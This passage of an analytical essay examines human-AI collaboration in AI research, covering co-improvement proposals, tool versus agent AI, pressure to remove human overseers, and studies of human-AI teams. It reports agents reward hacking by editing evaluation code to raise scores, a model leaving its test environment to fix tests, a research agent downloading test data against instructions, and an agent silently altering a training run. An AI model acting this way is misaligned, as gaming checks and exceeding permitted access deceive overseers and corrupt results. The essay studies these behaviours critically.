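Weston and Foerster want developers to treat research collaboration like any other skill, by building benchmarks that measure it and then creating training data and methods that raise the scores. Their paper lists the activities this training should cover, from choosing a problem to writing up the results. The table applies three of these activities to the team that wants to know whether new web pages would improve its model.

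| Activity | What people and AI do together | In the web-page experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | Define goals, find the failures of current systems and propose unexplored directions | Ask whether the model's weaknesses come from its data at all |
| Experiment design | Plan the protocol and settings, and propose further benchmarks and ablations | Agree that both runs must use the same learning rate |
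| Evaluation and error analysis | Study scores and individual failures, with AI covering large numbers of cases, and use the findings in the next round | Examine the model's errors before trusting a difference in scores |

An agent that had helped design the experiment and remembered why the learning rates had to match would have been less likely to lower one of them overnight. This is an advantage of collaborating with an agent from the start instead of calling it in to fix a fault. But Weston and Foerster don't say how a benchmark would distinguish a good partner from a merely capable one.

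Many existing benchmarks can't do so because they leave the partner out. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of collaboration between people and agents in science, lists LiveIdeaBench as a relevant test. LiveIdeaBench scores the scientific ideas a model generates from a single keyword on qualities such as originality and feasibility. A model could do very well on it and still ignore everything a colleague told it.

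*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) outlines a more suitable test for software engineering. It would compare four ways of working on real issues from open-source projects: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working at the same time, and a person and AI taking turns without waiting for each other. If one model did best alone and another did best with people, the usual rankings would not show it. The test would also measure participants' unassisted skill before and after they work with AI, to show whether they had learned anything. Such studies are slow and expensive, so the paper recommends developing simulated people for quick trials and validating them before use.

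*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to put co-improvement into practice. The researchers studied how people direct research agents to create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. They also built HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate reward hacking, where an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score should measure. Current agents did not do this well enough. The researchers then trained better partners using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, with simulated people in place of real ones.

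This gives Weston and Foerster some of the experimental support they lacked. The finding that people matter most for ideas also fits what OpenAI's staff reported about their recent models. But the evidence covers only one kind of research, and agents' failure to find hacks doesn't show that people would find them. Training with simulated people is also risky. If the simulated researcher always objects clearly to a bad plan, the agent may never learn to deal with a real one who hesitates, changes her mind or approves a plan she hasn't read.

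*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares research proposals that people developed with AI to proposals that people developed with each other, before and after a round of revision. Human judges did not rate the proposals written with AI significantly higher, which is evidence against the hope that adding AI automatically produces better ideas. But the comparison was with a human partner, not with working alone, so AI may still help about as much as a colleague does. That would be valuable to a researcher whose colleagues are busy. The two groups also nearly always chose different research questions, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

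### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from July 2026, makes an argument that doesn't depend on how intelligent AI becomes. Thinking Machines Lab trains models and builds tools that let customers adapt them. Its argument has four parts:

1. Work depends on knowing how to do things and what is worth doing.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, which means that people can use it without being able to put it into words. It also differs from one workplace to another and keeps changing.
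3. People gain this knowledge, and the judgement that goes with it, through continuous contact with the work.
4. AI that works in people's place therefore loses access to knowledge it needs, and people stop producing more of it.

Thinking Machines takes the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the rest of its argument largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. It reads Hayek as saying that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work, and that more intelligent planners would not solve the problem. The company expects a centralized AI to face the same difficulty. It also cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines in 2014. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said that to master a machine, people need the knowledge and skill to teach it.

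Thinking Machines concedes that some fields need no human participation. The strongest chess programs learn by playing against themselves, and AI models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. In both fields, the goal can be stated exactly and doesn't change, and the machine can access all the relevant knowledge. The company also accepts that machines should do any work they can do reliably on their own.

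Some AI research tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results, have a fixed and measurable goal, and the agent can read all of the code. Other tasks depend more on judgement. Whether to train on a new set of web pages, for example, may depend on what the laboratory wants its next model to be good at, or on an engineer's suspicion that a certain test no longer measures anything useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that models can train themselves successfully where they can check the answers, as in code and mathematics. The method works less well elsewhere, and models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgement.

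The most serious objection is that engineers' tacit knowledge can be recorded in what they do. An engineer may be unable to explain why she distrusts a result, but she repeats the experiment, rejects a change to the code and sends a worried message to a colleague. A model trained on enough such records might learn to distrust the same results without anyone stating a rule. AI laboratories are unusually well placed to try this because they do most of their work on computers and own the records.

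Thinking Machines would reply that such records soon go out of date as the knowledge changes. This is convincing for records of what the laboratory wants, since people can change their minds at any time, but less so for records of technical know-how. If judgement comes from contact with the work, an agent that runs a thousand experiments has that contact too, and it may learn things about unstable runs that no engineer has had time to learn. The argument is therefore a stronger case for people deciding what research is for than for people carrying it out.

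The essay treats human participation as a technical problem. Thinking Machines complains that people communicate with AI through "a small text box and a long wait", and it is developing models for live interaction instead. It also wants AI to know when to act alone and when to ask, as a good colleague does. The company thinks better design can remove any apparent conflict between participation and capability. Interfaces can improve, since a text box is a poor way to direct a complicated experiment. But calling the conflict a technical problem doesn't show that it can be solved, and a person's reading speed will limit even the best interface.

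The company's business depends on this view. It says it benefits when customers use their own distinctive knowledge, whereas a laboratory that offers everyone the same model benefits from absorbing that knowledge. This is a fair point about incentives, but the company also uses it to sell customizable models.

### When automation falls short

Even someone who hopes to automate a job completely has to decide what to build before that is possible. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika warn against building an imperfect version of the fully automatic system and improving it until it works. They reason that when such a tool can't do the whole job, people still need the expert, often at the most difficult moment, but a tool designed to replace the expert gives that expert little to work with.

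One example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In a study at MIT, it outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, but the radiologists did no better on average when they could see its predictions. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. CheXpert had no access to the patient's history, and radiologists could not discuss disagreements with it, so they could only accept its estimate or keep their own.

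Their second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, as designed. The crew, who had done little manual flying recently, suddenly had to fly by hand while at least nineteen warnings and messages appeared. They put the plane into a recoverable stall but never understood what was happening. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. A pilot who lands with one keeps her hands on the controls throughout, so she doesn't have to take over abruptly if the display fails. Airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with these displays than when planes land automatically.

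Autor and Manyika object to automation that takes over a whole job when it can do only part of it. They don't think that collaboration is always better. People don't want to help operate a lift, for example.

Coding agents differ from both of Autor and Manyika's main examples. An engineer can ask an agent for its reasons, which a radiologist could not do with CheXpert. She can also usually throw away bad code, whereas a pilot can't go back to before the stall. Autor and Manyika also claim that AI can't automate and collaborate on the same task at once, but this seems too strong. Shneiderman's pain-relief device chooses suitable doses automatically and still lets the patient decide when to receive one.

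Their argument is stronger for faults that nobody notices. The agent that repaired the training run at three in the morning didn't alert anyone, and the engineer couldn't discard a bad repair that looked like a good one. The developer of Curie, an autonomous system for scientific experiments, came to a similar view after finding it of very limited use, according to the developer's essay *Build AI Co-Scientists That Actually Help*. Such systems produce a lot of work at once, an early error can spread through all of it, and checking the result often takes as much effort as doing the work. The developer now favours tools that show each step and let the user change it, though this is one person's experience with an early system.

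Autor and Manyika expected in August 2025 that AI would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. Their argument could become obsolete sooner for some tasks than for others. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of the monitoring they do, so an engineer might soon leave monitoring to them and stop practising it, even though they would still sometimes need her help. Improving the agents could then make their remaining failures harder for her to handle before it makes them rare enough to ignore.

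Google stands to gain from either approach, since it sells AI for both automation and assistance. It also developed AMIE, a medical system that is one of the essay's main examples of good collaboration.

### Someone to answer for the result

Suppose the laboratory trains a large and expensive model on the new web pages because of the faulty comparison. Someone will have to explain why. An engineer who diagnosed the fault herself can say what she saw and why she chose the repair, but one who was asleep while an agent did this work can only repeat what it reported.

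In an essay for Newsday, Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, makes a similar argument about science in general. Scientists have to explain how they reached a result, including its uncertainties and limits. It can be unclear how autonomous tools work, so people may find their results hard to evaluate, attribute or trust. Hosseini concludes that science doesn't need such tools. He would reverse the usual arrangement and put "AI in the loop", so that people do the research and AI checks and strengthens it. He adds that estimates of the savings from autonomous research often leave out the cost of having people verify it.

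But people often answer for work they didn't do. The head of a laboratory takes responsibility for experiments that students carried out, and a company is liable for a product that no single employee understands. Accountability in these cases requires that someone can find out what happened and has the authority to act on it. An autonomous system with complete and readable records might meet that standard even if no person takes part in every step.

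Hosseini's point still applies where the records are poor. A laboratory head can question a student, who may admit to repeating an experiment until it worked. The agents' write-ups from InnovationEval contained little or nothing about their repeated runs, so a manager who signed off the write-ups would have taken the blame for the results without any real control over them. Accountability is therefore a strong argument for research that people can inspect, but a weaker one for research that they always take part in.

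### From "tool AI" to agents

The dispute over collaborative tools has a precedent. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute took it for granted that such AI would be an agent. He distinguished two designs:

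- A tool calculates which action would best achieve a given aim, and then shows the user the answer.
- An agent makes the same calculation, and then carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver can accept it, change the settings or ignore it. He thought that developers of almost any software could separate the calculation from the action and leave the action to a person. He argued that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and would have no reason to mislead anyone. He also disagreed that self-improving AI had to be an agent. A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.

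The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more convenient. An agent can act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act. It should often be better, because acting is a way to learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run the most informative experiment and spend longer on a hard problem. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the human games.

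Similarly, for the unstable training run, a tool with access only to the loss chart can suggest possible causes, but an agent that can open the data files can find the repeated characters.

Karnofsky himself moved towards this view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had thought the distinction between tools and agents probably explained why experts seemed unconcerned about dangerous AI, but gave up that explanation as he got to know the field. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He did not abandon the tool approach altogether, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

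Software engineering has largely gone the way Gwern predicted. Engineers now use agents that edit files and run programs because these are more useful than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, so engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

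These arguments count heavily against tools that can only give advice, but much less against co-improvement, because Weston and Foerster's research partner would also run experiments. Gwern compares a system that can act with one that can't. He doesn't compare an agent that can consult an engineer with one that works alone, but his reasoning favors the first, which can do everything the second can and also ask questions. It should never do worse, provided it knows when the engineer's answer is worth the wait. An agent may do worse if it has to stop for her approval even when she has nothing to add, and this delay is the basis of Gwern's economic argument.

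### The argument from competition

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If a person's part takes a share *h* of the original time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

However large *s* becomes, this factor stays below 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a program that trades shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the time each decision takes, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, while a competitor without the overseer could run much faster.

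The pressure to remove engineers also grows as agents improve. Suppose an experiment takes an agent nine hours and then needs one hour of an engineer's time. Leaving her out would save one hour in ten. If a new agent does its part ten times as fast and hers still takes an hour, the experiment takes 1.9 hours, and leaving her out would more than double the pace.

She may, however, improve the experiments during that hour. Suppose 80 per cent of them produce a useful result when she takes part. The laboratory then gets 0.8 / 1.9 ≈ 0.42 useful results per hour. Without her, it would need a success rate of only about 38 per cent to match that, since 0.38 / 0.9 ≈ 0.42. She would therefore have to more than double the success rate to justify the delay. But this calculation understates her value if failures go unnoticed, because a false result can mislead every later experiment that relies on it.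 Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disaster of this general kind. In high-speed trading, people struggle to find a fault and intervene before the losses mount.

The calculation also assumes that the agent and the engineer account for all of the time, but many AI experiments have to wait for a training run. If the run takes four days, the engineer's hour adds only about 1 per cent, and she can do other work during the run. *From AGI to ASI* points to a similar physical limit, since AI can't speed up chip manufacturing indefinitely. While computing is the bottleneck, keeping people involved in research adds little delay, and a laboratory has good reason to do so if they prevent wasted runs.

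When many experiments run in parallel, the engineer's time again becomes the limit. If each experiment needs an hour of her attention, she can handle eight in a working day, however many agents the laboratory has. The laboratory could hire more engineers, have her review only the most important experiments, or leave her in charge in name only. Gwern describes signs of such nominal control in the American drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its aircraft and operational pressure was slowly turning the pilots into rubber stamps. He also thinks human involvement can eventually make results worse, as he says it did in chess played by teams of people and computers.

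Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Karnofsky considered a version of this problem in 2012, when people told him that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power ahead of rival teams. He answered that the right response was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Weston and Foerster ask the whole AI community to embrace their vision. If keeping people involved slows a laboratory down, it will need some assurance that its rivals are accepting the same delay. Neither Weston and Foerster nor Thinking Machines explains how it would get that assurance.

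## Do engineers working with AI do better than either alone?

The argument from competition depends on how much an engineer adds to an agent's work, which experiments can measure. If people do better with AI than without it, the tool is useful, but the AI might have done just as well alone. Testing whether the person adds anything requires comparing the person and AI together against the same AI working alone. Both comparisons measure performance only on the current task. An engineer who finishes sooner with an agent's help may understand the result less well, and do worse later when the agent is wrong or unavailable. Most studies make only one of these comparisons, and readers can easily mistake its result for an answer to a different question.

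### Corrections and spoiled answers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Across the experiments, combining the two generally led to gains where people were better than the AI to begin with, and losses where the AI was better.

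Simple arithmetic explains how a competent person can make the result worse. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 unstable training runs, and an engineer working alone would get 60 right. Of the agent's 20 mistakes, she would have avoided 10. If she always knew whom to believe, together they would get 90. In practice she has to decide case by case. Say she corrects 8 of the agent's mistakes, but also overrules it in 12 cases where it was right. The team then gets

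80 + 8 − 12 = 76,

which is much better than she would have done alone and slightly worse than the agent. She improves on the agent only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. This gets harder as the agent improves. With an agent that is right 95 times, she can spoil at most four answers, even if she catches all five of its mistakes.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In most of them, an AI made a recommendation and a person made the final decision, as with the radiologists who used CheXpert. Few of the experiments let the person and the AI divide the work so that each did the parts they were better at, as engineers and agents can. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, which are more like programming than spotting fake reviews is, but these tasks made up only about a tenth of the data.

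### Checking published research

Two more recent studies looked at nearly the same task, reproducing a published paper's results from its data and code, but their findings were very different.

Brodeur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, with as little human guidance as possible. The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams. Both did far better than the AI-led teams, whose reproduction rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the human-only teams. The human-only teams also found 0.7 more major errors per team in the papers than the AI-assisted teams did. AI assistance therefore gave the researchers no measurable benefit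 and may have made them less alert.

*Build AI Co-Scientists That Actually Help*, by the developer of Curie, says the AI-led teams probably did badly because checking a large finished output takes so much work. The models of the time may also have been poor at running unfamiliar code, an explanation that has gained support since then.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with a much stronger agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts with the agent and 25 by hand, where they could use web search but not generative AI. A random draw decided who attempted each paper and by which method. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the difference, because five of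 them reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted attempts did.

In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything once the researcher had started it. Researchers therefore did much better with the agent than alone while contributing little themselves. Only the other six attempts help show whether people still add something. In one, the agent made major errors and the researcher had to redirect it. In another, it spent a long time on a wrong approach before stopping to suggest an alternative, which worked once the researcher approved it. Without a researcher, the agent might have failed at some of these six, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't test it alone on the same papers, so the size of the human contribution is a guess.

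They also measured time, not correctness, because nobody had established the right answers beforehand. This complicates the comparison with Brodeur and colleagues, who counted errors found. According to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), reproductions fail because of choices that papers leave unstated, such as how to treat missing values or which people to exclude from the sample. An agent that guesses such a choice correctly gets the published number quickly, and the researcher may never learn that there was a choice to question.

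In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into an AI-written research paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and its code. The other four also had an "audit agent" that could search the full record of the research and answer questions about it. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, against 0.25 for those without, and the paper's abstract reports this as a fourteenfold improvement. But the four people without the agent found only one error in total, and if they had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold.

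Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a suitable AI can make people better at finding errors, which ChatGPT did not do for Brodeur's teams. It is less clear whether the people were needed, because no audit agent reviewed the paper alone. In a test on another project, audit agents working alone picked out nearly all the false claims in a list where half were false. But one participant in the human study noticed that the agent had flagged an error that wasn't there, and got it to withdraw the claim by pointing to a figure.

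### Faster programmers and finished software

The best-known trial of AI in programming comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

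That slowdown is now out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust surveys in which engineers estimate their own gains. METR's follow-up, *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026), estimated the time saved at 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought that its method had stopped working and that the true savings were probably larger. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Any comparison of engineers with and without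 AI will have this problem, and it will get worse as the tools improve.

Saving time on individual tasks also doesn't guarantee more finished software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites interviews in which one practitioner reported that their weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of unreviewed changes, because agents wrote code faster than people could read it.

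Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue for removing people, shows how much reviewing can limit the speedup from AI. Suppose a team spends 60 per cent of its time writing code and 40 per cent reviewing it. If an agent makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2. If the agent also produces so much code that reviewing takes twice as long, the factor falls to 1 / (0.8 + 0.06) ≈ 1.2, because the extra reviewing takes up most of the time saved on writing.

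The same thing can happen in research. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to produce an empirical paper using Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together. Members also drifted apart because each worked in private AI sessions that the others could not see. Farach and colleagues suggest building AI that connects team members and makes their disagreements visible. They treat this as a design to be tested, and a single pilot under deadline pressure can't show how common the problem is.

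### Research agents with and without a scientist

Queen and colleagues tested their system, DiscoveryAgent, with and without a person steering it on one task, predicting how small changes to a protein affect what it does. In the autonomous version, the system chose its own hypothesis for each round of research. In the steered version, a machine learning scientist with experience of protein models could pick, edit or replace the hypothesis between rounds, and agents did everything else. The score is a correlation between the predicted and measured effects, where 1 would mean that the system had ranked all of the changes correctly. The steered version scored 0.551 and the autonomous version 0.531.

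Queen and colleagues report that the difference between the two finished models is statistically significant, with the steered model better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. That is good evidence that this model is better than the other one, but much weaker evidence that steering would help again. Testing that would require repeating the whole process several times with different scientists. The margin was also small. An ordinary coding agent that was simply told to keep going scored 0.530.

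The scientist contributed an idea by guiding the system towards learning directly from the measured mutations, while the autonomous version combined the scores of existing models. This fits what OpenAI's staff said about where their own key ideas had come from. The autonomous version's score would also have been meaningless without human intervention. During an earlier round, the system had downloaded some of the test data, against its instructions. The researchers discovered this with an audit agent, went back to the previous round, tightened the sandbox that limited what the system could reach, and ran the rest again.

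Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, varied how much people intervened in a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper. They tested seven arrangements on ten machine learning topics and counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Arrangement | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|
| No human input | 25% |
| Approval at every stage | 50% |
| Intervention at a few important decisions, such as the hypothesis and the experiment design | 87.5% |

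If people behaved this way, laboratories could get most of the benefit of human judgement with a fraction of the time. However, as *Agon* (2026) points out, the interventions were scripted and came at fixed points. The experiment therefore shows that good advice at the right moment helps an agent. It doesn't test the harder part, whether a busy person would notice that moment and know what to say.

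The Agentic Scientist seems to be the system best placed to answer this question, because its developers at Sakana AI built it for both kinds of use. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, present it as the successor to The AI Scientist. For one project they used it as an assistant. People chose the topic, an unusual way of training neural networks, and set rules that any solution had to obey. The system proposed methods, wrote the code and ran the experiments. People then applied the best method to a new kind of problem, checked the results and every reference, and toned down overstated claims. For example, they changed a claim that the new method significantly exceeded the standard one to say that the two were on a par. The text they added before submission came to 17.5 per cent of the draft's length. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the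 resulting paper as a talk.

On other projects the system worked autonomously. It found a way to help a language model retrieve the right fact from several the model had absorbed from long documents, which raised accuracy on an artificial test to 98 per cent.

Lange and colleagues call the two modes complementary because autonomous runs can cheaply screen many directions and people can turn the best of them into verified results. This division of work is sensible, but they did not test it by giving both modes the same problem. The assisted paper got into a main conference and the autonomous paper by The AI Scientist only got into a workshop, but these results are hard to compare because the models, topics and venues were all different.

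### Chess as a precedent

After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which players could consult computers. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, and teams of people with computers still beat the strongest machines playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs who ran several programs on ordinary computers. They beat players including grandmasters with machines of their own. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process. They knew which positions their programs tended to misjudge, when to make a program look deeper, and which one to trust when the programs disagreed.

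The advantage disappeared as the programs improved. Today's engines are so much stronger than any person that overruling them is nearly always a mistake. As with the unstable training runs, the engines left fewer errors for people to correct, and those errors were harder to recognise, but people could still overrule a good move as easily as before. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, most games at the top level now end in draws, so it is hard to show that a person adds anything.

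Some AI research resembles chess closely enough for the same to happen, and some of it doesn't:

| Feature of chess | Research that shares it | Research that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules decide who has won | Making a training program faster | Deciding whether a finding is important |
| Another game costs almost nothing | Experiments on small models | A training run that takes weeks |
| The goal never changes | Raising the score on a published benchmark | Choosing data to suit the plans for the next model |
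| Players can't alter the rules | Tests that run beyond the agent's reach | Evaluations that the agent can edit |

Lange and colleagues ran into the problem in the last row, because their agents could raise a score by changing the test, which a chess engine cannot do. They had asked the agents to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one of the models, the agent also changed the test so that the language model could answer each question several times and submit the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. None of the system's automatic checks caught the change, because nobody had thought to write a rule against it. People found it only when they checked the programs by hand.

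Chess also suggests that people may not be the only useful partners for AI. The winners in 2005 gained a lot from comparing programs, and AI agents differ from each other in similar ways. When Nadgir and colleagues ran the same Claude model in two different harnesses, it solved 82.1 per cent of the tasks in each, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With a third harness added, someone who always picked the best one for each task could have solved all 39. The agents couldn't have made that choice by comparing their stated confidence, which was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. For now, a judge that can tell which answer is right is very useful, whether it is an engineer or a separate program.

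### What expertise contributes

If people add judgement, those who know more about the task should get better results from the same agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks for this in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts, rated each user's expertise in the task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. The strictest measure, which Anthropic calls verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or code that the user had committed to the project.

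Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for everyone at intermediate level or above. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little. Expertise was especially useful when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15 per cent of the time and novices 4 per cent. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of these sessions without having written any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the others.

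Experts also handed over more of the work. One instruction from an expert typically led to 12 actions by Claude, while one from a novice led to about 5. Across all sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Being a programmer mattered less than knowing the subject. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30 per cent of sessions, and people in other jobs in 26 per cent. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in that task.

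These figures compare sessions of the same kind and similar value, but the expertise rating and the judgment of whether the session succeeded both came from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. If a session goes badly for some other reason, a capable user may seem confused, and the failure would then be wrongly attributed to a lack of expertise. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone went on to use the code.

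Ferris and Bonilla describe a case that shows what a verified success can miss. The manager of a software project for a healthcare practice, who had no training in software engineering, used agents to build a system for notes, scheduling and payroll that she could not have built herself. Her knowledge of the practice was enough where she could see the result, by trying a page before it went live, but problems arose in the parts she couldn't see. For example, several programs that monitored the backups checked only that certain steps had taken place, not that a usable backup existed. Anthropic's classifier uses signals like these to verify success. An engineer would have been more likely to ask what the signals meant, which suggests that the small gap between programmers and other users may understate what programmers know.

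### What people understand afterwards

If an engineer's contribution depends on what she knows, it matters whether working with an agent increases or erodes her knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study had no group without AI, because participants in such groups often use it anyway, so it compares only two kinds of AI help.

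The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered twelve questions about their own code, mostly from memory, such as which functions it contained, what a certain piece was for, or how the website would behave if that piece were different. The students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

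Finally, all of the students had to extend their websites with only the limited chatbot to help them, adding another way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Those who had used the agent lost most of their early advantage because they didn't know how to build on the good code it had left them. They scored only a little higher than the others, and once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for their better starting code, they did worse.

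Students with weak programming skills produced code as accurate as that of strong students when they used the agent, but they understood it less. The finished websites alone would not have revealed this difference. The students knew they understood less, and most still preferred the agent.

How the students used the agent made some difference. Those who pasted in the requirements got 65 per cent of the questions right, while those who translated them into technical instructions got 74 per cent. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file also did better than those who accepted them unread, but they were somewhat more skilled to begin with and still scored below the chatbot group's average. These are small subgroups of 27 people, and nobody had told the students that they would have to explain or extend their code, whereas an engineer who expects to maintain a program for years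 has more reason to read it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic, studied learning rather than engineers' understanding of their own code. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. This group finished about two minutes earlier than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. This result is more credible because it goes against the interests of Anthropic, which sells such assistants.

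Engineers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the answer, did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. The low scores came mainly from those who handed over the writing or the debugging. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Both experiments lasted a few hours at most, so neither shows how a year of working with agents affects an engineer's judgement. She might lose the habit of diagnosing faults herself, or she might get better at it because she sees many more of them. The second outcome is only likely if she follows what the agent does. With the unstable training run, she would have to learn that the repeated characters caused the jump in the loss, because knowing only that the run is healthy again wouldn't help her diagnose the next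 fault.

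## What must a tool show so that engineers can check its work?

The engineer can learn that repeated characters caused the jump in the loss only if her tool lets her see the damaged pages. Tools can show an agent's work in several forms. Each form helps answer a different question and can hide a different error.

| What the tool shows | Question it helps to answer | Error it can miss | Cost of reading it |
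|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | What does the agent intend to do? | The agent later does something else | A minute or two |
| Diff | Which lines of code changed? | A correct change that spoils the experiment | Grows with the amount of code |
| Action trace | What did the agent do, and in what order? | A check that the agent never made | High, because most steps don't matter |
| Written reasoning | What reasons did the agent give? | A reason that the agent left out | High, and the text needs interpretation |
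| Tests | Does the program work in the cases tested? | A fault in any other case | Seconds for the result, much longer to judge the tests |
| Experiment records | How did the agent get this result, and what else did it try? | A fault that affects every run | Minutes for a list of runs, hours for their details |
| Links from claims to evidence | Which run produced this number? | A badly designed run | Seconds for each claim |
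| Machine-checked proof | Does the program always meet its specification? | A mistake in the specification | Close reading of the specification |

### Plans and diffs

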